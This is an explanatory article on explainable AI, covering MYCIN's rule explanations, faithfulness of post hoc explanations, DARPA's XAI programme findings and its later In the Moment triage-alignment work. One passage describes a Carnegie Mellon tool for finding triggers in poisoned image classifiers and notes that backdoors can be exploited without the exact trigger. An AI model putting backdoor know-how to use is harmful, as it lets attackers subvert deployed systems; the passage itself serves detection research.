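# Explainable AI programmes, the limits of explanation, and the argument that humans are also hard to explain

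## What does it mean to explain a decision made by an AI system?

Explainable AI (XAI) comprises methods and research meant to let people understand why an AI system produced a given output, such as a diagnosis, a label on a photograph or a decision about a loan. The name spread after DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched a programme under that title in 2017, but the aim is much older. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) cites MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that already had a substantial explanation component.

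XAI addresses opacity. A decision-maker, whether human or machine, is opaque when the people who need to judge it cannot follow its actual decision process.

### From printed rules to trained networks

MYCIN advised physicians on treating infections. Its knowledge consisted of rules taken from medical experts. One rule was that if an organism's gram stain is negative and its shape is coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence, weighted at 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program explained its conclusions. The builders composed every rule from a library of 60 primitive functions and gave each function an English template, so the program could turn any rule into a readable sentence. During a consultation, it also stored a "history tree" of its goals, the rules it tried for each goal, and whether those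 rules succeeded.

When MYCIN displayed a question, such as whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then printed the rule it was applying, the conditions it had already established and the conclusion that the answer would help to settle. Typing WHY again showed the larger goal, and typing HOW showed the evidence, which was sometimes just a fact the physician had entered a few questions earlier. Producing these explanations took little extra work, because each was the rule itself put into English. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review written for DARPA's programme, call such explanations "fairly direct restatements of hand-coded rules".

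Even a perfect trace of a program's steps could leave out the reasons for them. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is too high. The program could print that it had found a patient's calcium level above 10 and set a reduction factor to 0.75. It could not print the medical reason, which is that high calcium, like digitalis, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace. The programmer had used that knowledge to write the code, but the code could run without it. When Swartout had medical students and fellows try the program in 1979, one of them asked why it called for a temporary reduction in the dose, and the trace did not include the reason.

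Nobody writes the rules of a neural network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that designers specify how such models learn, but not what they learn. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. To produce an output, each layer of the network multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the new values on. Anyone who has the file can read every weight and repeat every step. Peters (2022) calls this a "mathematical glass box" in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. A computer could therefore print a complete trace, but it would consist of arithmetic. No line in it need correspond to a condition such as "the gram stain is negative", and the effect of any one input depends on the values of many others. Researchers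 in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, have recovered some meaningful structure from these numbers, but Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

Rule-based models are not always easier to follow than neural networks. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposes a strict test of transparency, in which a person should be able to take a model's inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Whether a model passes depends on its size, so a rule list thousands of lines long fails, while a very small network might do better. From here on, "interpretable model" means one simple enough in structure that a person can follow its computation directly.

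### One refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this invented formula and lends to anyone who reaches 3:

score = 2 × monthly income in thousands of dollars − number of late payments − ½ × number of open credit cards

An applicant earns 2,800 dollars a month, has one late payment and holds four cards. The score is 5.6 − 1 − 2 = 2.6, and the bank refuses. Real credit models have more inputs, but the form is realistic. Lipton notes that the credit-scoring company FICO trained its models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a motive. Logistic regression also adds up weighted inputs, then converts the sum into a probability.

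If the applicant asks why, the bank might describe the causes of the output by saying that the cards took off two points and the late payment took off one. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) treats this as the core of an explanation, which should let an observer tell how far a particular input determined or influenced the output. An explanation that scores each input's contribution is called a feature attribution. Anybody can work one out on paper for the formula. For a network, software has to estimate it, and the best-known methods are LIME and Shapley values.

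A factor that causes a model's decision need not cause the outcome the model predicts. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". If the bank's model had learned its weights from past loans, having many credit cards might count against an applicant only because people with many cards had defaulted more often, for reasons that have nothing to do with this applicant.

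A justification gives reasons why the refusal was right. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) distinguishes this from an explanation, which only identifies the main factors behind a decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, expects a justification to set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and to connect them by an argument. A bank can know exactly what caused a refusal and still have no justification for it. If the formula deducted a point for being over 50, an accurate report of that would explain the refusal and also give the applicant grounds to contest it. Swartout's medical user noticed the same gap, having been given the steps but no reason to think them sound.

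Many applicants care less about either of these than about what they could change. A counterfactual explanation has the form "had this input been different, the decision would have been different." The applicant would have scored exactly 3 with 200 dollars more a month, 3.1 with one card closed, and 3.6 with a clean payment record. All three explanations are short and true, and somebody has to choose which one the applicant hears. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman to earn more, stay longer in her job and borrow less, but doesn't tell her that the model would have approved her had she been a man.

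Górski adds that a counterfactual may be of no use to the person who receives it. The term "actionable recourse" is reserved for changes that the person can make, such as cancelling a credit card but not becoming younger. But even a change the person can make may improve the outcome without justifying it. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which raises their score without making them more able to repay.

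Finally, the bank might describe how its system behaves in general, saying that higher income helps an application while late payments and cards hurt it. This is a global explanation, while an account of the single refusal is a local one. In the formula the two agree, because each card subtracts half a point whoever holds it. In a network, a fourth card might count heavily against a low earner and hardly at all against a high earner, so a true account of one case can mislead about the next. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that most of the methods then available are likely to be, at best, locally reliable and globally misleading. A global explanation can also mislead about a single case. Górski gives the example of a model in which income carries half the weight overall, although credit history decided the application at hand.

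Global explanations matter most for a user's mental model, meaning the user's working idea of how a system behaves. Researchers can test this mental model by asking the user to predict what the system will do. Mueller and colleagues argue that a series of local explanations does not provide the same information as a global one.

### Faithful or merely convincing

If the bank replaces its formula with a neural network that takes several hundred inputs, it can no longer read the causes of a refusal directly from the model. It therefore uses a post hoc explanation, an account produced afterwards by something other than the process that made the decision. The account often comes from a second, simpler model fitted to imitate the first.

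Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining a network with a simpler model that imitates it is a mistake when the stakes are high. If the simple model reproduced the network completely, a bank could use it instead of the network. Since it does not, it must be wrong somewhere, and nobody can be sure where. Even when the two models' outputs agree, they may reach them by different methods. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, an imitation could match the model's predictions closely by using race. The explanation given to a defendant would then cite race as the reason, even though the original model never used it. Rudin recommends that institutions use interpretable models from the start.

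Researchers disagree about how much performance would be lost by using a simpler model. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, see an inherent tension between performance and explainability. Rudin argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features, which includes most loan applications.

Rudin's objection concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the decision. This differs from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation sounds right to its audience. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical tool that highlights parts of a text as the grounds for a model's answer. The tool highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when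 it is wrong. Users soon do better with the tool because the odd highlights alert them to wrong answers, but none of the highlights accurately represent what the model did. Neither better results for users nor their judgement that an explanation seems right can therefore establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in some situations, such as when a judge relies on it.

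They are also wary of Rudin's remedy. They say researchers have to test the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" like any other claim. They also want faithfulness measured by degrees, possibly for single inputs, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information. This seems the right way to read Rudin's argument, which rules out a simple stand-in that is correct for every applicant but leaves room for an account that is correct about one. The bank can check some such accounts directly by running the network again with 200 dollars added to the income and seeing whether the decision changes. That establishes what the network would do, but not how it gets there. To check claims about how the network reaches a decision, researchers have to rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*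 (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. The problem extends to a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer.

In many banks, a loan officer would make the formal decision and the network would serve as a decision support system, meaning software that gathers information, ranks options or makes recommendations for a person who decides. An explanation then also needs to help the officer rely on the system appropriately, which means accepting its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting the advice when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish both from trust, which is an attitude people can hold or lack regardless of what they do with the advice. They also observe that high accuracy can hide the difference between appropriate reliance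 and overreliance. An officer who approves every recommendation from a system that is 95 per cent accurate will be right 95 per cent of the time without distinguishing good advice from bad.

### Who is asking

The bank's developers want to know whether the network has picked up something it should not have, such as a data-entry error or a stand-in for age. Attributions over thousands of cases help them, even when poorly presented. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), which drew on interviews, found that most local explanations were used by engineers and data scientists checking models before release, and that few reached end users.

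A loan officer needs to know where an AI system is weak and which facts it leaves out in order to judge when to overrule its recommendation. For the applicant, a technically correct explanation can be useless. Martens and colleagues contrast a list of the hundred most important inputs with a statement that 200 dollars more income would have been enough to get the loan. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) notes that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to state reasons when they deny a loan.

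An investigator or a court has to consider more than the one applicant. They need to know whether the bank treated a similar person differently, whether a forbidden factor influenced the decision, and whether the records allow anyone to check. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) observes that people concerned with fairness and accountability need assurances that go beyond the technical quality of the software. They need both the causes of a decision and its justification, and formats made for engineers serve them badly. Górski reports that lawyers did not know how to interpret passages of text with the influential words highlighted.

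These demands can conflict. The applicant wants the exact income threshold, but the bank considers that figure proprietary. An interpretable model does not remove the problem, because *GFGE* (2026) points out that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post hoc account automatically meets the recipient's need.

### Two questions

Much of the argument about explainable AI is about whether explanations are faithful to the model and whether they help people. An explanation might do one without the other. The random highlights, for example, were helpful but false. Only experiments on models and on the people who use them can settle both questions.

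The other question is what standard AI should be compared against. Before the bank had a formula or a network, it had loan officers, and nobody could inspect their brains. Lipton remarks that people's verbal explanations of their own decisions are also post hoc and seem unlikely to reveal how brains work. Psychologists have also documented confabulation, in which people give sincere but false accounts of why they acted. Some philosophers conclude that AI should not have to be more transparent than the human decision-makers society already accepts. Peters disputes this double-standard argument, a version of which he discusses as the "equal opacity argument". He replies that people who give a reason often hold themselves to it afterwards. A loan officer who blames a late payment for one refusal has some reason to treat the next late payer the same way, but attaching a post hoc explanation to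 a network does nothing to make its later decisions consistent with that explanation.

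## What did DARPA's explainable AI programme try, and what did it find?

DARPA formulated its XAI programme in 2015, spent a year surveying researchers, called for proposals in August 2016 and funded the work from May 2017 until 2021. David Gunning managed the programme until 2019, when Matt Turek took over. The two managers published a retrospective in the journal *Applied AI Letters* in 2021 with Eric Vorm, who led the evaluation, and Yunyan Wang, a technical adviser.

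Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. This definition requires global explanations as well as local ones. Gunning and Aha preferred the word "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because they wanted the work to draw on the psychology of explanation.

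DARPA had two kinds of user in mind, neither of whom builds AI systems. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that sifts through large collections of video, images and text. Many of the recommendations are false alarms, so the analyst has to decide which to report. An operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on missions has to decide which tasks to give it. In a presentation to prospective bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) listed questions these users would want to ask, including "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" He marked correction as "extra credit".

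### Three strategies

DARPA chose eleven teams from universities and companies to build explainable systems. Each team was to combine expertise in machine learning and in how people use computers. Gunning expected each to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year. He sorted their methods into three strategies: deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction.

Deep explanation means changing a neural network, or adding to it, so that it produces explanations along with its answers. A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN used this approach in software that answers questions about pictures. The researchers matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those neurons responded strongly to a picture, the software could turn their activity into a sentence saying that the object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. It could also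 highlight the relevant part of the picture, retrieve similar training cases and give reasons for rejecting other answers.

Another form of deep explanation trains a network to write out the reasons for a classification. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) shows a caption that identifies a downy woodpecker by its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown. Gunning and Aha note that a second network can learn to write explanations without identifying the features that the original network used. Such a caption could therefore describe the bird accurately but misrepresent how the original network classified it.

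A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas used tractable probabilistic logic models, an interpretable family that includes decision trees, to recognise what people were doing in videos of cooking and laboratory work. Because the model has a readable structure, the team could show it to users and let them correct it or add background knowledge.

In model induction, researchers leave the original model unchanged, experiment on it, and infer a simpler model of its behaviour. Rudin objects to this kind of imitation. Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, used model induction in a system called CAMEL. CAMEL looked for how a network represented concepts that people would recognise, then systematically included or removed those concepts and recorded how the output changed. It built a causal model from the results and turned it into a narrative for the user. *Beyond Explainable AI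 (XAI)* (2026) argues that widely used tools such as LIME still don't clearly distinguish correlation from causation, a weakness that CAMEL's experiments addressed.

### How DARPA meant to test explanations

The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the teams' work. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation and wrote the literature review by Mueller and colleagues. IHMC also drew up a model of what a good explanation should do. The explanation improves the user's mental model, a better mental model improves the user's work with the system, and experience of that work leads to appropriate trust. The evaluators measured the effects of explanations in five categories:

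- **Goodness:** whether the explanation has features that researchers have set out in advance as desirable.
- **Satisfaction:** how complete, useful and accurate users think it is.
- **Mental model:** whether users understand the system and can predict what it will do in new situations.
- **Task performance:** whether users do better at the job the system supports.
- **Appropriate trust and reliance:** whether users know when to accept its advice and when not to.

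The evaluators measured the AI model's accuracy separately. None of the five categories directly compares an explanation with the computation that produced the decision. The random highlights imagined by Jacovi and Goldberg could therefore score well on task performance. Tests of mental models come closest to checking faithfulness, because a false explanation will often lead users to predict the system's behaviour wrongly, but people can also predict it correctly for the wrong reasons.

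Gunning and Aha planned four experimental conditions. Some users would work with the system and its explanations, some with the same system and no explanations, and some with the same system and partial explanations. Others would use a standard system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparing either of them with users of the standard system can show whether the builders gave up accuracy to make their system explainable.

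The programme dropped its plan to compare the teams on common problems. Gunning had planned 18 months for the teams to demonstrate their systems on problems of their own choosing, followed by 30 months of comparative evaluation on common problems set by the evaluator. According to the retrospective, the managers soon concluded that they would learn more from a wide range of problems. Vorm's group instead produced a system for scoring the design of user studies, including the task, participants, hypothesis and analysis, which helped the teams run better experiments. But comparing a study of a video game with a study of chest X-rays cannot establish which team explains better, even if both are well run, so DARPA lost its best means of ranking the three strategies.

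DARPA had also asked IHMC for a computational model of explanation, a program that would predict from psychological theory how effective an explanation would be. IHMC was to check the program's predictions against the other teams' results. The retrospective calls this "a bridge too far". IHMC instead produced descriptive models, which helped the teams design their studies but could not replace testing explanations on people.

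### Whether explanations helped

The teams tried explanations on about 12,700 people. Researchers guided some 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call, while the other 10,800 worked alone, many of them through online services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Turek lists lessons from these studies in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for users to need help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting an explanation could make users perform worse.

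The other lessons are more informative than the finding about preference because they identify conditions, but Turek gives no figures for them. Their reliability depends on the individual studies.

Turek presents a study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare as evidence that explanations can help doctors to predict an AI system. The system looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which is common among battlefield casualties. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, explained its verdicts with a method called Bayesian Teaching, which treats explanation as the choice of good examples for a pupil. In simplified form, the rule is:

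probability of choosing a set of examples ∝ probability that a learner shown the set reaches the AI's conclusion × prior preference for such sets

For each X-ray, the researchers drew 10,000 random sets of four training images, each with one correct "yes", one correct "no", one false alarm and one miss. The "learner" was a copy of the system's final step, which turns scores for individual pixels into a verdict on the whole image. For each set, the researchers fitted the copy to those four images alone. They then chose a set that led the copy to the system's verdict with near certainty, and showed doctors its images with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to the output.

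Only eight people took part, seven trainee radiologists and a medical student. On average, they correctly predicted the AI's verdict on six out of eight X-rays. The researchers had chosen X-rays on which the AI was wrong half the time, so a doctor who diagnosed every case correctly and assumed that the AI would agree would have predicted only four.

However, the saliency map may have made the task easy. In this system, the map showed the network's pixel-by-pixel estimate of where the pneumothorax was, and the verdict depended on the high-scoring pixels. Participants saw the map for each X-ray before predicting the verdict, so they had already seen much of what it depended on. The study also had no group without explanations, so it could not measure how much the explanations helped.

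Folke and colleagues then showed participants the AI's verdicts and asked whether they would certify the AI for similar images. Participants certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and in 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. In 16 of those 25 cases, one reason they gave was that the AI had the correct answer, so they had apparently misread the X-ray themselves. Adding the four examples to the saliency map did not reliably change their decisions. The results are some evidence that the doctors relied on the AI appropriately, but they seem to have done so largely because they could read X-rays themselves.

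Oregon State University ran a larger experiment that did include a group without explanations. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe it in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. In the experiment, 124 people with no training in AI watched a program play a simple strategy game. The program controlled a tank surrounded by four quadrants and had to pick which one to attack. Participants tried to predict each of 14 decisions before seeing it, then wrote down at the end how they thought the program worked. One group received no explanations, another saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing the different kinds of reward the program expected from each choice, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

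Only the group with both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with none. The reward bars helped people more than the saliency maps did in predicting the next move, but the results in every group varied greatly from one decision to the next. The researchers found no evidence that any group improved with practice. The descriptions and predictions both measured users' mental models, but different explanations worked best for each.

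The retrospective similarly concludes that the programme as a whole found no universal solution. It compares explainable AI to a doctor who has to explain the same diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board, and says that systems able to adjust to so many kinds of user remain well beyond the state of the art. DARPA therefore left its successors a collection of methods, gathering the teams' code, papers and lessons into a public XAI Toolkit.

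### Learning to use an explanation

After the tank study, the Oregon State researchers suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the program because the program had no coherent picture of the game. They built a new program that played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II by predicting the results of its moves several steps ahead. Its predictions formed a branching tree that fully recorded how it reached each decision. Eleven people saw this tree, and eleven saw explanations of a program that did not look ahead. The people who saw the tree drew on the explanations in 48 statements about the program's reasoning, compared with 20 for the other group. They also had more material to comment on, so the counts are better evidence that people used the tree than that they understood the program correctly.

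The tree was complete but too large to take in at once, and the researchers went through several designs before settling on a display. Participants were also spending effort on working out how to study the explanations, so the researchers adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the 1970s for learning from exercises. Their version takes users through a series of decisions. Users write down what they think should happen, watch what does happen, look at the explanation, and then say why it happened and what they would change.

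The researchers tested this procedure on people who knew strategy games but not AI, and asked them to find flaws in the program's reasoning. All participants had the same explanations, but only some followed the procedure. Those who followed it reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found significantly more of the ten known flaws, and a significantly larger share of their reports was correct. The improvement therefore came from how people used the explanations. Dodge and colleagues concluded that understanding an AI system is a form of learning, and that researchers should design explanations as teaching.

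Charles River Analytics found that users may have many mistaken beliefs about an AI to unlearn. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes studies in which experienced players defended a base in StarCraft II and could hand half of their soldiers to an AI helper. They quickly formed theories about the helper. Some said that it was "scared of the big enemies". Others saw it fail a few times and did not want to use it again. Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail in that way.

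The team's first version of the task was too complicated to explain to non-experts in about an hour. For the final version, the team built a simpler helper designed to fail in roughly a third of the rounds. One hidden rule made it stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. The researchers guided participants through the explanations, had them read each one aloud and say what it meant, and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad play.

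After this training, participants understood the helper better and scored higher when working with it. They became better at choosing when to use it, and many learned to lure enemies away from the area that triggered the fault. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations. This is the programme's clearest case of an explanation producing appropriate reliance, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers had written the fault themselves as a short rule about soldiers and positions, so a short, true explanation had to exist.

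### When there is nothing to explain

An earlier experiment by the same team shows what can happen without that certainty. The team trained an AI agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board with paint while avoiding enemies. The agent regularly completed most or all of the first level. It sometimes moved towards an enemy and turned into a side path at the last moment, as a skilled player might. The researchers wanted to explain such moves with counterfactuals, for example that the agent would have kept going if the enemy had not been there.

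Druce and colleagues could not get sensible answers, because the agent's moves followed no consistent pattern when they changed the situation. They spent a long time looking for errors in their explanation software before they suspected the agent. They then removed the enemies, painted parts of the board in advance or moved the player, and the agent's score plummeted every time, even when the change made the game no harder. The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had learned no general rule about enemies or paint. The researchers compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so, and who has no idea what the character would do in another scene.

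Anyone who had watched the agent play could have plausibly but wrongly explained its behaviour as dodging enemies. By trying to explain it faithfully, the researchers found a defect that the agent's high scores had hidden. They then tried other training methods, all of which produced agents that did badly when the game changed, though to different degrees. In a game designed to offer many different levels, they trained agents on 10,000 variants. Agents trained with the original method then coped with 80 per cent of new variants, and those trained with another method coped with 90 per cent.

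Even with a consistent agent, the researchers had to choose among several true counterfactuals, as a bank does when it explains a refused loan. Druce and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy, in which flowers die because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people accept only the gardener's failure as an explanation. The team had no general method for ranking CAMEL's counterfactuals by how relevant a person would find them.

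### Letting users correct the system

An explanation may reveal a fault that the user cannot fix, so a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built a driving system that could also take advice. In *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020) trained the system on dashboard videos with people's descriptions of what the driver did and why. The system wrote an observation about the scene, such as "the light is red", converted it into an action, such as stopping, and used that action to plan its path. A person could supply an observation that the system had missed.

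In a driving simulator, the system failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at stop markings on the road. When Kim and colleagues gave it the advice "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign", it failed less often. Turek reports that the ability to take advice raised users' trust "significantly beyond explanations alone". The retrospective calls the result intriguing.

The evidence on trust comes from 20 people recruited online. Ten saw only how the car behaved. The other ten saw its behaviour with explanations, and then saw how it behaved before and after it received advice. Their trust may have risen because they could correct the car or because they had just watched it stop making a mistake, and the study could not separate these causes. A rise in trust also does not show that people could tell when the car would fail.

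Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave users the narrower job of looking for triggers in "poisoned" image classifiers. A trigger is a small mark on a picture that makes the classifier give the wrong answer because an attacker has tampered with its training. The researchers' tool altered pictures in ways that revealed what the trigger might look like, and the user then tested the likely candidates. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than the available automated detectors. The researchers also found that an attack could succeed without the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model. In this case the user had a definite question and could check the answer at once by running the classifier again.

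### The graph of accuracy against explainability

When Gunning presented the programme in 2016, he used a graph with accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. It showed neural networks as the most accurate but least explainable models, and decision trees as more explainable but less accurate. He labelled the graph "notional", and it had no units or measured data. Even so, this assumed trade-off shaped the programme. DARPA wanted to give developers a range of techniques so that they could choose how much of one to give up for the other.

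By 2021 the managers had changed their view somewhat. The retrospective says that explainability can improve performance, because training a system to produce explanations gives it more information to learn from. Berkeley's driving system fits this account. Kim and colleagues measured the distance between the path it planned for the next three seconds and the path a human driver took. Adding the part that linked written observations to actions reduced the median distance from 1.35 metres to 0.81.

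Turek's main example is *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018), a method for classifying images. It builds on the observation that when a network confuses two similar species of bird, the right answer is often its second or third choice. For each of the network's top choices, the method finds the patch of the picture that most supports that choice. A second network, trained on patches from pictures that the first classified correctly, judges how well each patch fits the proposed label. The method then combines the two networks' scores, which may change the answer. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly when the method considered the top three choices.

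| Pictures | Network alone | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| 200 species of bird | 82.3 | 85.0 |
| 120 breeds of dog | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| 100 variants of aircraft | 87.5 | 89.1 |

These gains contradict the idea that explanation techniques must reduce accuracy, but they do not show that an interpretable model can match a neural network at recognising birds. Guided Zoom adds a second large network to the first, and it works without anyone having to read or understand anything. The programme's results therefore do not settle whether simple models are less accurate than complex ones, as the graph seemed to suggest and as Rudin disputes for structured data.

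The user studies raise a different difficulty with the graph, which presents explainability as a property of a type of model. Oregon State's tree was a complete record of each decision, yet people needed a redesigned display and a review procedure to use it well. The Amidar agent was hard to explain because of what it had learned, and agents of the same general type learned more consistent behaviour when trained differently. How well users understood a system also depended on what they already believed and how long they had to study it.

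The graph's other axis is just as incomplete for DARPA's purposes, because it shows how accurate the machine is on its own, while the analyst and the operator would be working with the machine. Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may produce better results in a team with a person than a more capable one that the person cannot predict.

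## How did DARPA's aims change after the programme ended?

In March 2022, the year after XAI ended, DARPA announced a programme called In the Moment under Matt Turek, XAI's last manager. XAI had tried to help people understand an AI system well enough to know when to rely on it. In the Moment studies whether people will hand a decision to a system that decides as they would. DARPA started two more programmes in 2026. CLARA combines machine learning with checkable logic, and AI Forge again examines what happens inside a model.

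### Decisions without a right answer

The researchers who tested XAI's medical system could count how often doctors accepted a wrong diagnosis, because an X-ray could settle whether a lung had collapsed. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) concerns decisions with no agreed right answer. The programme's test case is battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. Researchers usually evaluate an AI system by comparing its answers with ones that people agree on, but two experienced officers may respond differently to the same situation without either being mistaken.

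DARPA borrowed the approach of its In the Moment programme from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about exactly where the edge of an organ lies, so researchers compare an algorithm's outline with the spread of outlines that experts have drawn. If the algorithm's outlines fall within that spread over many trials, researchers call it comparable to a human. In the Moment compares an algorithm's choices with the spread of people's choices in a similar way, and also tries to match the algorithm to one particular person within that spread.

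Researchers first measure how the person decides. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of triage scenarios that suits this purpose. Each scenario gives some background, a question and several possible answers, labelled as showing a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. The attributes come from earlier literature and interviews with triage experts.

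They then tune an algorithm to the person's attributes. This does not always require retraining. The software in *ALIGN* (2025) selects a different system prompt for each attribute it is meant to match. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a language model receives before a question.

The alignment score measures how well the tuning worked. Suppose a medic favours members of their own unit in eight out of ten scenarios that test for this. An algorithm that does so in seven is close to the medic on that attribute, and one that does so in two is not. The score condenses such comparisons into a number.

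Finally, researchers check whether the number predicts trust. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the system. The 2022 plan was to show triage professionals unlabelled decisions from an aligned algorithm, an unaligned "baseline" algorithm and a human professional, and to ask which decision-maker they would delegate to.

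### Whether alignment predicts delegation

The main published results come from a conference presentation by the programme's evaluators, McVay, de Visser and colleagues. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* reports on 64 military medical personnel, drawn from a group of 75 mostly made up of combat medics. The evaluators measured four attributes. "Merit focus" is how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation, and "affiliation focus" is how far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own unit. The other two are how much medics protect themselves and whether they look for more casualties or stay with the ones they have.

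Each participant answered the scenarios and then saw decisions from an AI tuned to resemble them, a baseline AI, and an AI tuned to differ from them. Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several combined. Both results were statistically significant, but correlations of this size correspond to only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

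The delegation result looks much stronger. When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they chose the aligned AI 85 per cent of the time. The two findings are compatible, because a small but consistent preference is enough to decide a choice between two options. But since participants had to pick one of the two AIs, the result does not show how many medics would have kept the decision for themselves. The presentation also gives no figures comparing the aligned AI with a human professional.

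McVay and colleagues also tested whether answers on a screen reflect what people do under pressure. An algorithm tuned to a medic's questionnaire would be of little use if the medic acted differently in the field. In a less constrained triage exercise in virtual reality, participants' attribute scores predicted their behaviour, including the order in which they treated casualties and their decisions about evacuation. The presentation does not say how large these effects were. A journal paper, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), also reports that alignment predicts both trust and delegation.

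British researchers ran their own trials with DARPA's tools in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, by the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, describes the design. The researchers measured participants' merit focus, their affiliation focus, and the weight they gave to the length and quality of a patient's remaining life. Participants worked through scenarios at a desk and then in virtual reality. They reviewed the decisions of a "medic" whose priorities either matched or clashed with theirs, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

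Hiding this kept participants' general feelings about AI out of the results. But a medic in the field would know, so the trials measured something different from the choice that medic would face. Dstl published its account in March 2026 without any results, so the British trials cannot yet confirm or contradict the American ones.

### What a score leaves out

Medics can learn from an alignment score how closely an algorithm's choices resemble their own, but not why the algorithm made them. A medic and an algorithm might both treat the same soldier first, the medic because the soldier is losing blood fastest and the algorithm because the soldier comes first on the list. They would stop agreeing if somebody reordered the list. A faithful explanation would reveal this problem in advance. The 2024 dataset makes such accidental agreement less likely by isolating one attribute in each scenario,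 but only for the attributes the researchers thought to measure.

Other researchers distinguish agreement about a decision from agreement about the reasons for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies how each affects people's reliance on an AI adviser. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should mirror human reasoning, includes a survey about life-or-death decisions such as who gets a kidney. The survey's options distinguish an AI whose process people can easily understand, one that reasons as they would want to, and one whose reasoning they can modify. An algorithm could score highly on alignment without having any of these properties.

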